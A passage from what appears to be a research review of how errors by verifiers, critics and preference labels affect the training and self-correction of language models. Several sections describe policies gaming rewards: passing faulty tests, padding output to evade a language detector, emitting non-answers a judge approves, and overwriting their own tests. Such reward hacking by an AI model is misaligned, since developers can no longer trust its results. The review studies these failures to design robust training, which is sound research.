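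Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the stricter tests, and judged about 48 percent to be genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the stricter tests, so GRPO reinforced only those programs.

The faulty programs probably didn't spread because they had little in common. "Certainly" works on any sum, but a gap in one task's tests usually helps only with that task. In the largest source of missed errors that persisted through training, all 55 programs that were actually wrong were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so the tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without producing a general trick. A right program also earned the same reward as a wrong one, so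 the reward didn't favor switching from right programs to wrong ones.

Zhang could predict which tasks would have the most missed errors during training by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The rank correlation between each task's missed errors in this sample and during training was 0.80. About half of the missed errors came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

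Missed errors could still do harm in other settings. In the experiment, training improved accuracy on unseen tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points with either set of tests, so there wasn't much improvement for missed errors to prevent. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. A stronger model working on a large codebase might find a trick that passes many tests at once.

### False criticisms that the policy can't avoid

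A policy can escape false criticisms only if it sometimes produces a correct answer that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every answer in English. The false-criticism rate began near 1, but Qwen soon switched to Chinese. OLMo's workaround was less useful. It got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both models then learned arithmetic, but after a longer delay than with the formula mark.

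Very few accepted answers may be enough to start this process. If 1 percent of the 256 answers in a step avoided English and a fifth of those were right, one such answer would earn a reward about every two steps. In a group of four, that answer would have an advantage of +1.73, so training would strongly reinforce even a rare success.

This can't happen if the verifier rejects every right answer in a field, whatever its form. All the rewards are then 0, so GRPO gets no signal and the policy learns nothing about that field. Egashira and colleagues argue this but don't test it. The damage lasts until the verifier is fixed, but the policy isn't rewarded for getting worse.

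In practice, a verifier can reject a much larger share of correct answers in one language than in others without rejecting them all. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, used an exact-match verifier to check answers to the same 80 mathematics problems in three languages. It rejected 64.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 12.2 percent in English and 7.3 percent in Chinese. It accepted no wrong answers, so J was 0.36 for Japanese, 0.88 for English and 0.93 for Chinese.

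Formatting caused 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections, because the model had put angle brackets around the number. The problem wasn't specific to Japanese, since the same verifier was harshest on English answers from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. An average error rate for each verifier would hide these differences, as would a test that used the same answer formats in every language.

There is little evidence about how this affects training. Zhou and colleagues report a single-language run of Qwen3-4B in which all answers within each group received the same reward at all five logged steps, so the model learned nothing. They attribute this to the verifier accepting or rejecting all the right answers in a group, but problems that were too easy or too hard could have the same effect. In another test, training raised true accuracy from 64.7 to 73.5 percent while the gap in reward errors between the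 best and worst languages grew from 41.7 to 50.0 points. That test had only 68 answers per model, but it suggests that a policy can improve for a while without dropping a format that the verifier rejects.

False criticisms that occur naturally can also do lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small model accepted answers that the checker had wrongly rejected. Developers therefore can't assume that a policy will always overcome false criticisms.

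### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes both errors at once. The verifier rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake. If α = 1 for a problem, then J = −β, which is negative if the policy ever gives the wrong answer in the key.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys that the policy was especially likely to match. They used wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems as the answer keys for training the same model. After removing the answers that turned out to be right, they had 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

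Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Compared with training on correct keys, average accuracy across the benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With only wrong keys, the policy's average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give those answers. In what Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop", the policy soon became more certain of its existing mistakes and explored fewer alternatives.

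The model trained on wrong answer keys did slightly better on its first attempt than before training. But with several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1 percent fewer problems than the untrained model. The first-attempt improvement may have had little to do with mathematics, since a reward just for putting the answer in a box worked at least as well. So training on wrong answers can make a model's answers look better organised while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

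These results don't show that the missed errors did most of the damage. In another run, Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys. Such a key also rejects the right answer but seldom matches the policy's own mistakes. Accuracy still fell 6.7 to 27.8 percent below the untrained model's. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with no rewarded answers, so the harm probably came from the few chance matches. A single rewarded answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.9, which pushes the policy strongly towards that answer.

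Human mistakes caused losses of a similar size. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 62 percent of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The errors include both false criticisms and missed errors, which can't be separated afterwards, but the losses show that the problem also occurs with large models and real mistakes.

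### Structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They say structure determines whether a policy learns more slowly, stops improving or collapses, and rate determines how much it loses within each of those outcomes. They define an *exploitable missed error* as a systematic one whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. This is why random flips on 40 percent of questions can do less harm than a missed error triggered by a single word, even if that word seldom appears at first.

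It also reconciles some results that seem to conflict. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues found that policies tolerated many random errors, while Zhu and Kang found steady losses even when only 10 percent of keys were wrong. Random errors can cancel out over many updates, but a wrong key pushes the policy toward the same mistake every time the problem comes up.

Exploitable errors also arise without researchers planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged mathematical answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy stopped writing real answers and the judge still approved its output. In another study, policies that could overwrite their own tests did so in almost every attempt and solved about 1 percent of the tasks properly. Some policies don't discover such a loophole, either because they are too weak to produce the output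 that triggers it or because they seldom try it while they can earn rewards by doing the task properly.

The survey's conclusion is plausible, but its evidence is narrow. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, whose controlled comparison used only arithmetic. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts how GRPO responds to random errors, but no theory yet does this for exploitable ones.

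### Learning only from rejections

If missed errors do damage through undeserved rewards, a developer could stop rewarding accepted answers. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* for verifiers with reliable rejections but unreliable approvals. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have errors. On the five benchmarks they used, 21 to 73 percent of the Qwen3-4B answers that the verifier accepted were wrong, compared with at least 95.8 percent of those it rejected.

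Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) makes rejected answers less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled, much as Elkan and Noto treated proteins missing from their database. For each rejected answer y, the loss is:

ℓ(y) = (2/κ) log(1 + e^(κΔ)), where Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the answer's probabilities under the current policy and the untrained model, and κ is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.1. Training pushes against an answer with strength 2σ(κΔ), where σ is the sigmoid function. This strength is 1 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.54 at Δ = −10 and 0.09 at Δ = −30. Training therefore almost stops pushing down an answer once the policy makes it much less likely than the untrained model did.

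This loss tells the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. If every answer in a group is wrong, pushing them all down could simply lead to other wrong answers. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by a group weight:

w = c / G

G is the number of answers in the group, and c is the number that the verifier accepted. The group's loss is w/G times the sum of ℓ(y) over its rejected answers. If the verifier rejects all 16 answers, w is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy. If it rejects 12, each rejected answer gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3 before dividing by G. If it rejects 8, each gets 0.5, for a total of 4. Accepted answers affect how strongly the policy learns from rejected ones, but the loss never directly trains the policy to imitate them.

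Xu and colleagues trained models with partial checks, then tested them with full test suites or correct answer keys. They measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a problem is right. For Qwen3-4B, the average over five benchmarks was 46.9 percent before training, 48.9 percent with GRPO and 52.9 percent with NOPO. A method that gave accepted answers one-tenth the weight of rejected ones reached 50.7 percent, so giving approvals less weight helped on its own.

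The advantage depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming problems:

| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO did much better with one attempt, even though it rewarded some wrong programs, so a user who wants one good answer would still prefer it here. NOPO did better with many attempts because it kept more variety in its answers, so it suits a system that can generate many candidates and check them properly.

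For their main results, Xu and colleagues trained and tested models on the same problems, but hid the full tests during training. The gains carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5 percent on three other programming benchmarks with NOPO, compared with 23.3 percent with GRPO and 23.7 percent without training. Long runs could become unstable, so they limited training to 150 steps and kept a checkpoint from before the policy's outputs became too random.

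NOPO shows that a policy can improve despite many missed errors if criticisms are reliable, but the verifier still has to catch a sizable share of errors. On code and logic problems, where the verifier caught at least a third of wrong answers, NOPO beat GRPO by 3.0 to 6.7 points in pass@16. On olympiad problems, where a language model checked its own work and caught only 9 to 13 percent of wrong answers, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 points with the larger one.

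False criticisms would be a more basic problem for NOPO. The method would make every correct answer that the verifier rejected less likely, and it has no direct reward to reverse this. At most about 4 percent of the rejected answers in Xu and colleagues' initial measurements were correct, so their experiments don't show how many false criticisms NOPO can withstand.

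## Do preference comparisons cancel the difference?

When a critic judges answers one at a time, a false criticism makes a sound answer rate too low, and a missed error makes a flawed one rate too high. A preference pair records only which of two answers ranked higher. If one answer is sound and the other flawed, both mistakes favour the flawed answer, and only their combined rate matters. The difference between the two mistakes matters again when both answers are sound or both are flawed. It can matter less, though, than whether the mistakes correlate with a feature of the answers, such as length.

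### From two verdicts to one preference

Suppose a critic checks a sound answer A and a flawed answer B separately, and the developer prefers whichever one passes. With independent verdicts, there are four possible outcomes:

| Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Probability | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Flagged | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A, correct |
| Flagged | Passed | αβ | B, wrong |
| Passed | Passed | (1 − α)β | Tie |
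| Flagged | Flagged | α(1 − β) | Tie |

If the developer breaks ties with a coin, half of them become wrong preferences, so the wrong-preference rate is:

ε = αβ + ½(1 − α)β + ½α(1 − β) = (α + β)/2

It follows that 1 − 2ε = 1 − α − β, which is Youden's J. If the rate of false criticisms falls and the rate of missed errors rises by the same amount, ε doesn't change. This holds even if the two verdicts aren't independent, because any extra reversals are offset by fewer ties.

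If the developer drops ties instead, the wrong-preference rate among the remaining pairs is:

ε = αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

A preference can now be wrong only if the critic makes both mistakes on the same pair.

| Critic | Wrong preferences, coin toss | Wrong preferences, ties dropped | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0.2 | 20% | 5.9% | 32% |
| α = 0.4, β = 0 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| α = 0, β = 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 40% |

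A critic that makes only one kind of mistake, of either type, therefore never reverses a preference, but the developer loses 40 percent of these pairs. Unlike the coin-toss result, these figures depend on the verdicts being independent.

Dropping close pairs is common. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses and argues that this wastes expensive judgments. The paper keeps the ties and replaces the usual preference model with two extensions that also assign a probability to ties.

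### Two sound answers or two flawed ones

If both answers are sound, a false criticism of exactly one creates a spurious preference, which happens with probability 2α(1 − α). If both are flawed, a missed error in exactly one has the same effect, with probability 2β(1 − β).

The balance depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 pairs at random and drops the ties. If 10 percent of answers are flawed, about 810 pairs contain two sound answers, 180 contain one of each and 10 contain two flawed answers. If 90 percent are flawed, about 10 pairs contain two sound answers, 180 still contain one of each and 810 contain two flawed answers.

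| Critic | Correct preferences in either case | Spurious preferences, 10% flawed | Spurious preferences, 90% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4, β = 0 | 108 | 389 | 5 |
| α = 0, β = 0.4 | 108 | 5 | 389 |

When the policy is mostly right, false criticisms create more than three times as many spurious preferences as there are correct ones, while missed errors create almost none. If the developer broke ties by flipping a coin, all 820 pairs of equal quality would get an arbitrary preference whatever the critic did, and the difference would disappear again.

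When spurious preferences are random, each of two sound answers is equally likely to win, so over many pairs the model learns that they are about equally good, and the spurious preferences mostly add noise. But if the critic flags sound answers that contain a certain formatting mark, every spurious preference favours the answer without the mark, and no difference in correctness offsets this bias.

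*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) is meant to handle such pairs during training. It estimates whether each preference is right, reversed or a tie, and trains the policy not to separate the answers in a tie. It bases this estimate on how strongly the policy already favours one answer, so it can't tell whether a tie contains two good answers or two bad ones.

### What a wrong preference does in DPO

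Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, a policy that earns high rewards while staying close to a reference policy. For a given reward r, the best such policy gives answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for r gives λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the policy can act as its own reward model. The loss for a pair is:

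L(chosen, rejected) = −log σ(λh)

h = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

The first part of h measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. If λ = 1 and the policy has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, then h = 1.39, σ(λh) = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 1.61.

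The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−λh), which is 0.2 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.8 for the reversed one. A wrong label therefore has a stronger effect as the policy improves. If two of ten such pairs are reversed, the eight correct labels and the two wrong ones push in opposite directions with the same total strength, 1.6. DPO stops improving the policy at that point, although clean labels would keep pushing it to separate the answers further.

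Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this with a loss they call robust DPO, or rDPO:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first term is the ordinary loss, scaled by the chance that the label is right. The second subtracts the loss for the opposite label, which cancels the average effect of reversed pairs. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the original scale. This is the general correction for noisy labels, with one error rate instead of two.

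With ε = 0.2, the loss in the example becomes −0.24 for a correctly labelled pair and 2.07 for a reversed one. The average loss over eight correctly labelled pairs and two reversed ones is 0.22, the same as with clean labels. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.33, to the strength of every update. This also strengthens the updates from reversed pairs, but correctly labelled pairs outnumber them.

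Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. By this measure, for pairs with one sound and one flawed answer, dropping ties is better than breaking them by coin toss. With α = 0.4 and β = 0, breaking ties by coin toss makes 1,000 pairs equivalent to about 360 clean ones, while dropping ties leaves 600 clean pairs. With α = β = 0.2, dropping ties leaves 680 pairs, equivalent to about 530 clean ones.

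In a test of rDPO, GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With 40 percent of 10,000 preferences reversed, the average score for positive tone was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with clean labels. The same correction applied to a reward model raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The test used only pairs with a clear difference in score, so it included no near-ties.

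### How much preference noise costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a small model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, treating a larger reward model's preferences as the true ones. Below 30 percent noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45 percent noise. This pattern fits the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, under which the harm from noise grows slowly at first and then rapidly.

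Later experiments gave conflicting results on the size of the loss and on whether rDPO helps. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both report results for 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models trained on Anthropic HH, a dataset in which people chose between two replies from an assistant. The table gives win rates after the researchers reversed some of the labels.

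| Study | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |

The two studies used different judges and compared the models with different opponents, so only the changes within each study are informative. They may disagree about rDPO partly because they set ε differently. Nishimori and colleagues set it to the share of labels they had flipped, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting. HH already contained wrong labels, and a search could correct for those as well as the added flips. That would explain why rDPO beat DPO by 2.6 points in the second study even without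 added flips.

Nobody knows exactly how many HH labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 percent. If those errors were random, flipping another 40 percent of labels would bring the total to 48 percent, making the labels nearly random. Yet DPO won 70 to 80 percent of comparisons with that many labels flipped. Either the estimate is too high or many of the disputed pairs are close calls where the label hardly matters.

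Training a separate reward model does not reliably protect against flipped preferences. In Wang and colleagues' results, flipping 40 percent of the preferences lowered DPO's score by 15.6 points and the reward model's by 10.3. With a smaller Qwen model, the drops were 17.2 points for DPO and 19.5 for the reward model. These reward models only picked the best of 20 answers, so the comparison does not cover the effects of training a policy against them.

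*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) directly compares models trained on partly flipped preference labels with a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no loss from the flips. DPO's win rate was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped and 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped. The corresponding rates for rDPO were 49.4 and 40.0 percent.

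Luo and colleagues also tried to find the wrong labels by giving each pair a reliability weight that falls when the policy contradicts the label. This method won 53 to 55 percent of comparisons at every flip rate, but it flagged only about 30 percent of the reversed pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been reversed. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it applied its corrections to reversed and correct pairs alike. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so much of their gain probably comes from milder training rather than from catching errors.

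Any such method is also limited in what it can find. Luo and colleagues show that, if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even a detector given the true preferences is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true difference in reward. The error rate is 12 percent at d = 2 and 50 percent for a tie, so developers who want to catch reversed labels on close pairs need a second opinion.

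### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Nishimori and colleagues studied preference errors that are more common in one direction. Suppose the first answer shown is better in 80 percent of pairs, and a rater labels all of those pairs correctly but gets half of the other 20 percent wrong. Swapping the two answers reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference, so the loss stays the same. Nishimori and colleagues use this to show that such errors are equivalent to a uniform error rate, which here is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent.

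This result concerns the position of the answers, not false criticisms and missed errors themselves. It also requires the two positions to hold similar kinds of answer. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. If GPT-4's answers always came first, their style would predict the rater's mistakes, and a reward model could learn to favour that style. Shuffling the order of the answers wouldn't prevent this.

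For random errors, they propose a *symmetric loss*, in which the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant K. If z is the reward difference and ℓ(z) the loss, reversing a share ε of the labels gives an average loss of:

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

With a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᶻ), label noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant. The same model therefore remains the best one, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. On HH with 40 percent of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss reached 82.1 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for DPO. However, a symmetric loss recovers the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another.

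Wang and colleagues take another approach for both reward models and DPO:

L = −log[(eᶻ + a) / (eᶻ + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary log loss for predicting the noisy label. It mainly reduces the influence of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. At ε = 0.2 and z = −3, the gradient with respect to z has magnitude 0.95 under the ordinary loss, 0.12 under this one, and 1.29 under rDPO. As a result, training may also fail to correct the model when the label is right and the model badly misjudges the pair. In the HH experiment with 40 percent flips, this loss raised the win rate from 69.8 to 85.6 percent for DPO, but only from 69.7 to 72.6 percent for the reward model.

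Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε does no harm with their loss function, which would help developers, who rarely know ε. But they assume that every pair has a definite winner, so the proof doesn't cover spurious preferences between equally good answers.

R3M, an older method for corrupted human feedback, gives each comparison its own adjustable offset, which can account for a wrong label. A penalty keeps most offsets small. Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's guarantee requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, but collecting more preferences doesn't make raters more accurate.

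### When raters share a bias

Human raters also make systematic mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tendencies to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent answers that are wrong. A rater who likes length may invent a fault in a short, sound answer or overlook one in a long, flawed answer. When the two are compared, either error makes the long answer win. A rater who likes agreement would favor an answer that repeats their own opinion in the same way.

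In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy preferences.

| Method | Type of flip | None | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
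| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |

For DPO, flipping 10 percent of labels by length did more harm than flipping 40 percent at random. The results are slightly erratic, since DPO did better with 20 percent length flips than with 10, but the gap between the two kinds of flip is much larger than this variation. Dr. DPO helped with random flips at every rate, but fell below both DPO and chance once length flips reached 20 percent. Dr. DPO discounts labels to which the model gives low probability, so it may have discounted correct labels because the model had already learned the length bias.

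Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips from random errors in the reward scores, and found that the type of noise made no significant difference. None of these types of noise consistently favoured a surface feature such as length, so their result doesn't conflict with the length experiment.

Knowing the overall error rate isn't enough to correct a bias. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, a linear model learned preferences from features of the answers. The angle between the learned and true directions was 0.38 when preference labels were flipped at random and 0.59 when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature. The rDPO correction, which uses the overall error rate, left both angles almost unchanged, though it brought the size of the learned preferences closer to the truth.

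A developer could instead model how the chance of a flip depends on the answers, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does. The paper tests this on flips generated by a logistic model of the answers' features, which favours a method that fits such a model. Real biases may depend on features the developer hasn't thought of. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing methods had difficulty detecting feature-dependent errors.

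With RLHF, the policy can also exploit any bias the reward model has learned, much as it exploited trigger words in arithmetic. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't search for new outputs the rater would prefer, but it still learns the bias in those pairs.

### Approval labels without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single outputs marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It raises the probability of desirable outputs relative to a reference policy and lowers the probability of undesirable ones. Each kind of label has its own weight, so a developer can make approvals count more than criticisms or the reverse.

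Call the weight of an approval w₊ and the weight of a rejection w₋. At the start of training, pushes of equal weight are equally strong in both directions, so the average push on each kind of output is:

- sound output: (1 − α)w₊ − αw₋
- flawed output: βw₊ − (1 − β)w₋

Training should push sound outputs up and flawed ones down, which requires:

β/(1 − β) < w₋/w₊ < (1 − α)/α

Suppose a critic rejects 60% of sound outputs (α = 0.6) and approves 10% of flawed ones (β = 0.1). With equal weights, the average push on a sound output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training makes sound outputs less likely. If rejections count only 0.3 times as much as approvals, the push becomes +0.22 for sound outputs and −0.17 for flawed ones. If the critic instead often misses errors, rejections should get more weight.

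A suitable ratio exists whenever J is above 0, but pairs need no such adjustment. If a coin toss breaks ties, the same critic has ε = 0.35, so most of its preferences between a sound and a flawed answer are still right. Pairing therefore suits a developer who doesn't know which error is more common. A developer who does know is better served by separate labels, which also keep information that pairs lose, because two approvals and two rejections both count as ties.

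This advantage remains largely theoretical. Alongside their length experiment, Cho and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on four models without adding errors to the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, KTO's length-adjusted win rate was between 2.3 and 8.7 points lower than DPO's. However, they trained on paired preference data, which favored DPO, and they didn't vary false criticisms and missed errors separately. Weights also can't remove a systematic bias. If raters approve long answers whatever their quality, a model trained with KTO will learn to write long answers, just as one trained with DPO would.

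## What happens when a model or a person acts on a false criticism?

A false written criticism can do harm before any training happens, because a model or a person may respond to it by changing work that was sound. Labels, rewards and preferences affect a model only through training.

Suppose a critic checks a set of drafts and a model revises every draft that the critic marks as flawed. Let f be the share of flawed drafts, r the chance that a true criticism leads to a repair, and h the chance that a false criticism spoils a sound draft. Then:

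change in accuracy = f(1 − β)r − (1 − f)αh

The first term counts repairs and the second counts spoiled drafts. With f = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.4, r = 0.3 and h = 0.5, 1,000 drafts turn out like this:

| | Flawed drafts | Sound drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Criticised | 120 | 80 |
| Passed | 80 | 720 |
| Effect of revision | 36 repaired | 40 spoiled |

Revision lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, even though most of the critic's criticisms are correct. Removing all the false criticisms would keep 40 correct drafts from being made wrong, a gain of 4.0 points. Catching all the missed errors would send another 80 flawed drafts to the reviser, which would repair 24 of them, a gain of 2.4 points.

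This critic makes 80 errors of each kind, so false criticisms cause a larger loss only because h is larger than r. The average loss is 0.5 drafts per false criticism and 0.3 per missed error. If r were 0.6 and h were 0.2, the loss from missed errors would be three times the loss from false criticisms.

By the same formula, acting on criticisms does more good than harm only if more than h/(r + h) of them are true. The critic's precision of 60 percent is below the 62.5 percent required here.

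### How often revision repairs or spoils an answer

Early results on self-correction, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, were discouraging. One example is the 2023 paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. McAleese and colleagues write that self-correction in that period succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information during the correction than when it relied only on its own judgment.

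In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models without a special reasoning mode reviewed their own answers. They spoiled 342 right answers and corrected 233 wrong ones. In 69.6 percent of the spoiled answers, or about 238, the main cause was a fault that the model had invented. This is slightly more than the total number of corrections, and without these false criticisms self-correction would have raised accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions, 1.8 percent on medium ones and 1.1 percent on hard ones. The formula predicts this order, since easy questions leave few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

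Other measurements give very different rates. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three difficult question sets with two correction methods. In CoVe, the model writes and answers its own checking questions, while in RARR it looks for outside evidence. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. Revision raises accuracy when the share of first answers that are wrong exceeds the figure in the table's last column.

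| Setting | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe | 40.8% | 7.5% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Chemistry model, always told it is wrong | about 6% | 22–32% | 79–84% |

In the chemistry test, the critic objects to every answer, so α = 1, β = 0 and the two middle columns are r and h. Its criticism carries no information, yet the model still gave up about a quarter of its right answers. The loss from negative feedback also grew during training, from 3.2–3.7 points at the first of three stages to 8.7–9.2 points at the last, after preference optimization. The study concludes that the model treats the feedback as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence about it.

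If revision continues for several rounds, the two errors differ even more. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a model by the chance that it keeps a right answer, which is 1 − αh in the notation used here, and the chance that it corrects a wrong one, which is (1 − β)r. If both stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches:

(1 − β)r / [(1 − β)r + αh]

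In the worked example, that limit is 78.3 percent, whatever the accuracy of the first drafts. Without missed errors, it rises to 85.7 percent. A false criticism can undo a repair made several rounds earlier. Without false criticisms, repaired drafts stay correct and flawed drafts get another chance of repair each round, so the limit rises to 100 percent. The paper reports evidence that the two chances stay roughly constant. Reaching 100 percent is still unrealistic, because the drafts that remain wrong after many rounds are likely to be the ones the reviser can't repair at all.

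### When a reviser can reject a criticism

The value of h depends partly on whether the reviser can check the criticism. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) asked models for a total, giving them either the source figures or only an unreliable memory of them. With the source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right total in all 96 trials in which someone confidently asserted a wrong value, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on all 32 problems. Both models could recalculate the total, so h was zero. Without the source, the tested models either repeated the wrong value they had inherited or declined to answer, and a true correction helped them no more than a false one. Weaker models were more likely to accept a confident wrong value even when they had the source.

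The wording of a challenge also affects whether a model abandons a right answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) challenged 20 right answers from each of several models. The question "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of its 20, while more compliant models abandoned none. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned any when a critique addressed the reasoning but made no claim about the answer. Most of the harm seems to come from telling the model that it was wrong, whatever else the critique contains. With 20 cases per model, though, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent.

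A developer could train the reviser to resist criticism more, but this may lower r along with h. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two kinds of change separately: giving up a right answer when a user objects without offering new information, and correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, suppressing the first can weaken the second.

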